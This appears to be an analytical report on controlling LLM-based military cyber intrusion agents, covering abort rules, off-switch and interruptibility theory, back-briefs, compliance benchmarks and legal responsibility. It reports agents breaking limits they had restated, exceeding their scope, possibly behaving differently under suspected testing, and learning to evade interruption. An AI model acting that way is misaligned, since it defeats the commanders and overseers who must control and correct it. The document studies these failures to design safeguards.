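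Stopping is most dangerous in the middle of a change. Suppose the agent has to pause the server's message service, lower its capacity and start it again. If the agent stops after the first step, no messages get through, and it has completely disrupted a server it was ordered only to degrade. Engineers can reduce this risk by dividing the work into short steps that each end with the server working, and by letting the agent abort only between steps. The agent should also have a tested way to undo each step before starting it. These precautions can still fail if someone else changes the server at the same time.

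If the provider's technicians have noticed the slowdown and changed the settings themselves, restoring the old values could undo their repair, so the agent should reverse only changes that nobody has altered since. Restoring the values also requires access, which the agent can lose at any time.

The staff can avoid some of this by making the reduction lapse after, say, ten minutes unless the agent renews it, rather than relying on the 08:00 expiry. The server would then recover whether the agent stopped, crashed, lost its connection or was deleted. Trains have a similar device, a handle or pedal that applies the brakes when the driver releases it. Some effects, such as deleting data, can't work this way.

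### Self-deletion and the missing record

Help Net Security reports that the Army's planned ECHOTRIBBLE agents are supposed to destroy themselves once they have neutralised a target, ideally before the victim notices. Tom's Hardware adds that they should preferably leave no trace. The self-destruction has a humanitarian argument behind it. The ICRC wants new rules that require autonomous weapons to allow timely deactivation or, where necessary, to destroy or neutralise themselves, so that they don't stay dangerous after their purpose has passed. An agent that nobody can reach could pose a similar danger.

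But in the press accounts, ECHOTRIBBLE destroys itself after it succeeds. An agent built that way would never delete itself if it never found its target, and neither would a copy of it on another device, unless its developers added a time limit. Deletion also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, so a logistics agent that erased itself at 02:10 couldn't restore the server by 08:00.

The agent's record would be lost too. If the hospital lost data that night, investigators would need to know which systems the agent changed, when, and what it had seen before it acted. Without the record, a commander couldn't show that the agent had respected its limits, nobody could establish whether the signs of a hospital had been there at 02:30, and the next agent would be deployed with the same fault.

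An intrusion agent should send its record while it works, and delete itself only after headquarters has confirmed receipt and the server is back to normal. If it left a full log on the enemy's server, the enemy could read or falsify it. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) describes agents that store compressed records and upload them when they return to a better connection, but those agents protect friendly devices and can expect such a connection eventually. Sending the record this way conflicts with ECHOTRIBBLE's requirement to report as little as possible, and it may be impossible for an agent in an air-gapped network. In that case, the commander would have to accept in advance that nobody may ever learn what the agent did.

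### The logistics order as a decision table

The thresholds below are invented, and the staff would need to test them. "Restore" always includes a report.

| What the agent finds | Before the effect starts | While capacity is reduced |
|---|---|---|
| The address and the second feature don't both match | Don't begin, and report | Restore if the changed server is still identifiable, otherwise call the duty officer |
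| Hospital messages are late and getting later | Don't begin | Restore when the delay reaches the trigger |
| Hospital data is on the same machine | Hold and ask the commander | Restore first, then ask |
| Time is running out | Withdraw at 04:00 | Restore in time for 08:00, and finish even if it takes longer |
| Headquarters doesn't answer | Don't begin | Keep the approved effect until the hourly approval expires, then restore |
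| A message widening the order fails verification | Ignore it, don't begin, and report | Ignore it, make no new changes, and restore if headquarters can't be reached |
| No permitted way forward | Report "no effect, limits respected" and withdraw | If the agent can't restore, leave the server alone and call the duty officer |

When several rows apply, the agent should follow the one that ends the effect soonest. The agent's permission to restore must also last longer than its permission to attack.

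### Stuxnet

Built-in limits of this kind are older than language models. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Its logic was fixed, and analysts at the security company Symantec worked out much of it from the code. The worm interfered with machinery only if it found particular industrial controllers connected to particular equipment. It was also programmed to stop spreading after 24 June 2012.

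Stuxnet's target check worked well in one sense, since there are no confirmed cases of it damaging machinery at other plants. But by September 2010 Stuxnet had reached roughly 100,000 computers, about 40% of them outside Iran. The check controlled only the sabotage, so a copy on the wrong computer did no damage there but could still spread. The end date came two years after Stuxnet was discovered, too late to help. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* uses Stuxnet as its example of why an air gap is poor evidence that a weapon's effects will stay inside.

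For the logistics order, confirming the server before reducing its capacity isn't enough. The agent needs separate abort criteria for entering a machine, copying itself and changing something. A tool like ECHOTRIBBLE also needs a limit on its total number of copies.

Stuxnet's developers could at least work through every case before release. A language-model agent could recognise a hospital that its developers had never considered, but it could also decide that its end date no longer made sense. The end date and the limit on copies should therefore stay in fixed software that the model can't change.

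### Boundary rules and silence in research on defensive agents

*Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense*, a NATO workshop report, treats risk as a combination of impact, the harm an agent can cause, and reach, how far that harm can extend. Reach should never exceed what the mission needs. The report suggests restricting an agent's resources and its movement between networks, adding manual overrides, and making some actions depend on input from a person. Requiring input is the best of these for an agent that operators can't reach, because the action stays blocked without it, whereas an override fails if its signal can't get through.

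The report also considers keeping an agent's rules in a separate partition, so that any change to them makes the agent destroy itself "and perhaps even the device it affects". Stopping an agent with corrupted rules is sensible, but destroying the device would be a dangerous default on a shared machine, because anyone who tampered with the rules could make the agent wipe out the hospital's systems along with the brigade's.

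Kott, who co-chaired the workshop, sets tighter boundaries for defensive agents. They may take destructive action only on the computer where they reside, and may copy themselves only under exceptional, well-specified conditions within a friendly network. An intrusion agent can't follow either rule literally, because it works on other people's computers. The nearest equivalent is to confine all changes to one named system.

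The most instructive difference is in what an agent does when it gets no answer. De Lucia and colleagues describe a scenario, with illustrative timings, in which a defensive agent detects malware and asks its command node for instructions. After about three seconds without an answer, it asks two neighbouring agents. After ten seconds it stops waiting and acts alone, isolating the malware first because it isn't sure of its assessment. A neighbour's reply then arrives late, with an invalid signature. The agent concludes that the neighbour is compromised, neutralises it and replaces it with a copy of itself.

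Acting after a timeout makes sense there, since malware keeps doing harm while the agent waits, and the devices belong to the agent's own side. By default, an intrusion agent should not act after a timeout, because the harm comes from its own actions. It should also discard any message with an invalid signature, which could come from a fault or a trick, and never treat it as a reason to attack the sender. De Lucia and colleagues mention an alternative in which the agent defers to a human analyst when its confidence is low or moderate, but it would still act alone when it is confidently wrong.

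The workshop report also sorts actions by what the agent does when it has no communications. Some actions are reflexes that people can't override. Others have a default that planners chose beforehand and operators know about. A third group has no default, so the agent must wait for outside information. Restoring the server could be a reflex, and ending the effect when approval expires could be a known default. Acting on a new target belongs in the third group, so the agent should not do it if it receives no reply.

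### The off-switch game

Alignment researchers have asked the related question of whether an agent would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) models a robot whose objective is to satisfy a person's preferences, though it is uncertain what they are. The robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that following the brigade's traffic to a standby server is worth 10 points to the commander, and a 20% chance that it costs 20 because the hospital uses that machine. Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and switching off is worth zero. If the commander knows the truth and blocks only the harmful case, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. In general, with U as the action's value to the person:

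E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best the agent can do alone. A rational person's veto can't make the result worse, so an agent that is uncertain about the action's value has a reason to leave the switch working. If it were sure the action was worth 10 points, waiting would gain it nothing.

The result also depends on how well the commander judges. If the commander is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3.2 points, less than acting. The basic game also assumes that the commander always answers. If the commander answers with probability q, and no answer means no action, waiting is worth 8q, so acting scores higher when q is below 50%. An agent that reasoned this way would attack the standby server because nobody could tell it not to. "No answer means no action" therefore has to be a fixed rule that the agent can't set aside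 when its own estimate looks favourable.

### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong study how interruptions during training affect what an agent learns. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch them from outside. If it rains while the robot is outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. If trainers interrupted an intrusion agent whenever it came near a hospital system, it might similarly learn to avoid the interruptions, for example by concealing its location.

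The remedy is to keep interruptions from biasing what the agent learns. The training treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and has the agent learn as if it would not be interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong show that Q-learning, a common learning method, already has this property, and that Sarsa, another common method, can have it after a small change. Their proofs concern long-run learning under idealised conditions, so they are limited evidence about a language model.

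The operator can also choose what the agent does when interrupted, so it could restore the server instead of stopping. But the theory doesn't supply that safe routine, and it assumes the interruption reaches the agent. In an air-gapped network, only software travelling with the agent could trigger an interruption, and that software would be running on a machine the enemy controls. If the commander has no connection to the agent and the effect doesn't expire by itself, the commander should treat the operation as irreversible when deciding whether to approve it, even if the agent has instructions to restore the server.

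## How can a commander check that an agent has understood its orders?

A commander who may be unable to stop an agent after launch has a strong reason to check beforehand that it has understood the order. Armies already do this with people. In a U.S. Army back-brief, subordinates tell the commander how they intend to accomplish their mission. Officers often do this twice, first repeating what the commander wants and why, and later explaining their plan. The Marine Corps has a similar "confirmation brief", which, according to Marine Corps University's *8-23 Brief Purpose*, also helps the commander and staff find gaps in their own plan.

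A language model can give a back-brief in seconds, and staff should ask for one. Under the logistics order, an agent might explain that it will cut the server's capacity to 150 messages an hour, which would show that it took "half" to mean half of the current traffic. It might also say that it plans to continue until 08:00 even if the whole force has crossed by 05:00. The commander can then correct the order before launch.

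### What restating an order proves

A good back-brief from an officer is also some evidence of how the officer will act, because the commander knows the officer, who expects to be held accountable for the result. A model's restatement is weaker evidence, because the model can summarize its orders correctly and, hours later, make a tool call that contradicts the summary. OpenAI's agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their scope, but attacked it anyway.

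*ICLWorld* (Liu, Li et al., 2026) measured a similar gap in harmless tasks. Agents worked on a computer or with a simulated robot under unusual rules, and answered a multiple-choice question about the rules before their first action. GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the computer questions correctly but succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. With the robot, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Many of these failures probably happened because the tasks were hard, so the gap doesn't measure disobedience. But a commander also has a problem if an agent understands "restore by 08:00" and can't do it.

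*MetaAct* (2026) comes closer to measuring obedience. In a simulated online shop, agents broke a rule at a rate of about 40% whether or not the prompt stated it. In simulated science tasks, the rate was 70% either way. When software enforced the same rules, the rates fell to 1% in the shop and zero in the science tasks.

Conversely, an agent could obey a limit that it omits from its back-brief. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) describes a model trained to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. The training raised its compliance from 4% to 90%, but the model became worse at listing its constraints when asked. The commander should still delay the launch after such an omission, because nobody can tell this agent from one that has missed the limit.

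An agent can also lose track of a limit after a perfect back-brief. During long missions, the surrounding software often replaces earlier text with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this in simulated business and computing tasks where a forbidden action was available. Agents committed no violations in 100 runs when the summary kept the limits, but committed violations in 87% of runs when it left them out. Staff should therefore keep the limits in fixed text that the software never summarises, and ask for a new back-brief at each hourly renewal of approval.

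### The same order in several wordings

An agent that has understood an order should behave the same way when someone rephrases it. Staff could write several versions of the logistics order, have officers confirm that they mean the same thing, and run the agent many times on each version in a test network. They should compare the agent's actions, since it may restate every version the same way and still act on them differently.

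Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* with a harmless rule that required agents to put a marker under every Python function they added or changed. The researchers ran each of 86 programming tasks three times with each wording.

| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 complied | Claude Sonnet 5 complied | gpt-oss-120b complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% |
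| Direct order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% |
| Condition ("If you add or modify...") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% |
| Prohibition ("Never add or modify...") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% |

The study used only one sentence for each style, so some of the differences may come from the particular sentences. But all three models followed the condition less often than either kind of direct order. This matters for intrusion agents because nearly all abort criteria are conditions, such as "if hospital messages are eight minutes late, restore the server". Staff can turn part of that condition into a direct order, "check the delay every minute", and let software outside the model apply the eight-minute threshold.

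Firmer wording doesn't always improve compliance. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), models had to keep to a limit while a user asked them to break it. Average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% with a stricter wording, then fell to 85.0% with the strictest. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6% to 41.1% between those last two wordings.

Some behaviour is less sensitive to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models set priorities, reports that its results held up when another model reworded 262 of its prompts, though it cautions that other rewordings might have an effect. Consistency also doesn't prove that an agent has understood its orders, because it might misread every version of the logistics order as permission to follow the brigade to its standby server.

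### Scenarios in which the goal conflicts with a limit

To find such mistakes, staff need tests in which breaking a limit would help the agent. Ying and colleagues ran five models through six kinds of task with the limits fully visible. In 300 runs where no forbidden action was available, the agents committed no violations, which proves very little because they could not have committed any. In another 300 runs where a forbidden action was available, they committed violations in 9.33% of runs, even though they could also finish the task legitimately.

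A test network for the logistics order could contain a hospital account that gives quick access to the brigade's server and a slower, permitted route. In another version, the hospital account would be the only way in, so the agent should report failure. The test should also continue after 02:00, because an agent that chooses its route well may still fail to restore the server when the hospital's messages slow down.

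Staff should test separately how the agent responds to orders from apparent superiors. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) reports that a manager's authorisation sharply reduced compliance with a rule in every model tested. Obeying a superior is usually right in an armed force, so staff should test the same message from different senders. The agent should accept a verified extension from the officer named in the tasking, but reject an identically worded one from a colonel in another unit.

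An agent may take a wrong action even if it can recognize that the action is wrong. Li and colleagues tested models under pressure to meet a performance target and found that the models often judged their own actions unethical afterwards. Staff should therefore score what the agent did on the network and use its explanation only to look for the cause of its behavior.

### Comparison with operators and lawyers

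Many situations have no agreed right answer to score the agent against. For these, staff can give the same situations to the agent, experienced operators and legal advisers, without showing any of them the others' answers. If all the people would stop but the agent continues, it has probably misread the order. If the people are evenly split, the commander needs to clarify the order before anyone can judge the agent.

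Existing military tests show that good answers about ROE don't guarantee lawful decisions, so staff should compare decisions as well as knowledge. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests knowledge of military doctrine, and the best models scored above 93% in most categories, including mission-specific ROE. *WARBENCH* (2026) used 136 military scenarios, and every model had gaps in its compliance with the law of armed conflict. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations and targeting protected sites 27%. The two tests used different methods, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

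*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) found that models regularly chose dual-use targets in simulated conflicts, and that the choice of model was the main predictor of legal risk. An armed force that replaces its model should therefore repeat the comparison with operators and lawyers.

### AI agents and a NATO exercise order

In *Evaluation of AI Agent Accelerated Cyber Operations Planning*, Sarjakivi and Moilanen (2026) gave AI agents a realistic operations order and ROE and had them write plans. The material came from the 2025 Locked Shields, a NATO exercise in which national teams defend a fictional country's military systems and critical infrastructure against cyber attacks. All 17 teams received the same scenario, ROE and order. The researchers couldn't obtain the teams' own plans, so they compared the agents' plans with the approaches that most teams described in their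 reports after the exercise.

They built five agents, each with more help than the one before:

| Agent | What it had |
|---|---|
| 1 | A simple prompt |
| 2 | A more careful prompt |
| 3 | The careful prompt and a searchable store of documents |
| 4 | The same, with selected background information placed directly in its instructions |
| 5 | The same as agent 4, plus a tool that looked for weaknesses in the plan |

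Sarjakivi and Moilanen ran each agent three times with each of three language models and kept the best plan from each set, which left 15 plans. Three experts who had led national teams in the exercise then scored these plans.

Agent 4 did best, scoring 7 out of 10 for its overall plan and 80% for whether a team could carry it out. With GPT-5, it also got full marks for choosing what to defend first. All the other agents invented some of the systems to be defended or gave incomplete lists. Agent 5 analysed agent 4's plan further to improve it, but ended up with a worse grasp of the order, concentrating on technical details, some of them invented, and losing the complete list of systems.

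The agents were poor at deciding how many people to use. On average, they proposed teams 85% smaller than the human average. Some of that difference may be defensible, because the most successful human teams were also 23% smaller than average. Disagreement with people is a reason to investigate, but not proof that the agent is wrong.

Keeping the best of three plans also makes the agents look more reliable than they are, because their results varied a lot between runs. If an agent makes a serious mistake in half of its plans, at least one of three will be free of it about 88% of the time, but a commander who asks for only one plan has a 50% chance of getting one without the mistake.

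The study doesn't show whether the agents understood the ROE. The experts judged whether each plan was workable and whether its priorities and resources were reasonable, but they weren't asked whether it followed the rules. The agents also didn't carry out any of the plans. Forgetting a system in a defensive plan leaves it unprotected, but an intrusion agent that forgets a hospital may damage it. Newer models would probably write better plans, but that wouldn't resolve these problems. A more direct test would have an intrusion agent act on an order in a realistic test network while legal advisers score each action against the ROE.

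### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an agent completes 300 independent test runs without a violation. If its true violation rate were 1%, the chance of such a record would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. At 95% confidence, the tests therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs:

Highest rate still plausible = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Clean runs | Highest rate still plausible | Chance of at least one violation in 100 missions at that rate |
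|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

The last column shows the worst case, and the agent's true violation rate may be much lower. But a commander who plans 100 missions after 300 clean runs can't rule out a better-than-even chance of at least one violation.

Making test runs independent is a bigger obstacle to more testing than paying for them. At $168 a run, the median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra in AISI's Zero Energy test, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and 30,000 runs about $5 million. But running an agent 300 times in one network mostly shows how it behaves in that network. Li and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated an 8.8% upper limit on Claude Opus 4.7's violation rate. Its 80 clean runs covered only 40 scenarios, so they used 40 as the sample size. The same method would have given a limit of about 4.5%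 for 80 independent runs.

Even a properly calculated upper bound on an agent's violation rate is less reliable on unfamiliar networks, because it applies only to missions that resemble the tests. In Ying and colleagues' tests, five models that could see the restrictions and had a forbidden action available committed no violations in 250 runs across ten kinds of task. Someone who saw only those runs would have put the violation rate below about 1.2%. In the other six kinds of task, the same models had a rate of 9.33%, nearly eight times that bound.

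New surroundings don't always change an agent's behaviour much. When Liu and colleagues moved computer tasks to applications with a different layout and navigation, the two strongest models succeeded about as often as before. But those applications had the same functions as the originals and nobody in them was trying to deceive the agent, and a commander can't assume either of an enemy network. An agent may also behave differently if it suspects it is in a simulation, as tests of GPT-6 Astra suggested.

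Staff can reduce the problem by testing the agent in many different networks, including some built by people who haven't read the tasking. They should also reserve some networks for a final test and not use them while revising the tasking. Otherwise they may end up wording it to suit the test networks.

### Legal review of a new weapon

Some of this testing can support a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether international law prohibits the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The Lieber Institute's panel report notes that US policy also requires a legal review of weapons, including cyber weapons. Under the *Law of War Manual*, not every cyber capability is a weapon, so some tools may not receive the same review. An agent bought to collect intelligence could be one of them, even if it could also disrupt a server. Reviewers should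 therefore consider what the agent can do as well as what its buyers intend to use it for.

Pouw and Pijpers, also writing for the Lieber Institute, question whether Article 36 reviews can deal with systems that may act differently after the review. An intrusion agent's behaviour can change when engineers update the model, retrain it or alter the surrounding software, or when the agent receives a new tasking. A full weapons review for every tasking would be impractical, and the commander's legal adviser is already responsible for checking particular operations. A workable compromise would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after each technical change and repeat the legal review if the results differ.

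### Who answers for a faulty translation

If an operation harms civilians, lawyers usually judge the commander by what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. This protects a commander who took proper care and was unlucky. The standard is difficult to apply when a commander relied on an agent, because armed forces have little shared experience of what reasonable reliance looks like. Participants at the 2025 legal workshop also raised this worry. A back-brief alone seems too weak a defence, because agents often state a rule correctly and then break it. Testing the agent in varied networks, in situations where its goals conflict with its limits, would be a much better defence.

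Suppose the legal adviser approves the commander's words "must not suffer", but the tasking author encodes the version that stops the agent only after it detects harm. The supplier's software applies the rule exactly, the agent detects no harm, and the hospital loses access to its patient records.

On one view, the commander is responsible for what an agent does. US Army regulations make commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". Criminal liability is narrower. Under Article 86 of Additional Protocol I, as the panel report summarises it, commanders are criminally responsible for subordinates' breaches if they knew or should have known about them. In 1946, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for failing to control troops who violated the laws of war. But an agent, unlike Yamashita's troops, can't itself commit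 crimes, so it may make more sense to ask whether the commander's decision to use it was lawful.

Pouw and Pijpers warn that the speed and scale of AI operations can remove meaningful human involvement, making it harder to hold anyone accountable. In the hospital case, each person could blame someone else's work, and an honest drafting mistake would probably not count as a war crime.

The panel was less pessimistic. Its members thought that the more a state relies on AI, the more responsibility it has to account for the machine's errors, and that it can't transfer its legal duties to a company or an ally. The state would then answer for the harm even if no individual had committed a crime. The legal argument is persuasive, but the force still wouldn't know whose work to correct.

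One reasonable division of responsibility inside the force would be:

| Fault | Who should answer first |
|---|---|
| The order is ambiguous, and the staff have pointed this out | Commander |
| The legal advice omits a protection that applies | Legal adviser |
| The rule differs from the approved order | Tasking author |
| The software doesn't apply the rule as the supplier promised | Supplier, under its contract |
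| Tests revealed the problem, and the commander launched anyway | Commander |

The hospital case falls in the third row, but the commander and the legal adviser would share the blame if they never asked to see how the author had translated the order. A supplier might share the blame too if it knew its software couldn't detect this kind of harm but didn't warn the buyer. The panel noted that companies don't generally focus on the law of armed conflict and suggested that procurement rules could give them a reason to.

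The tasking author should therefore give a back-brief as well. Before launch, the author could translate the rules back into plain English for the commander and the legal adviser, and list every choice the order left open. Either of them could reject a sentence such as "The agent stops when it detects harm to the hospital, and continues if it can't tell" in a few seconds.
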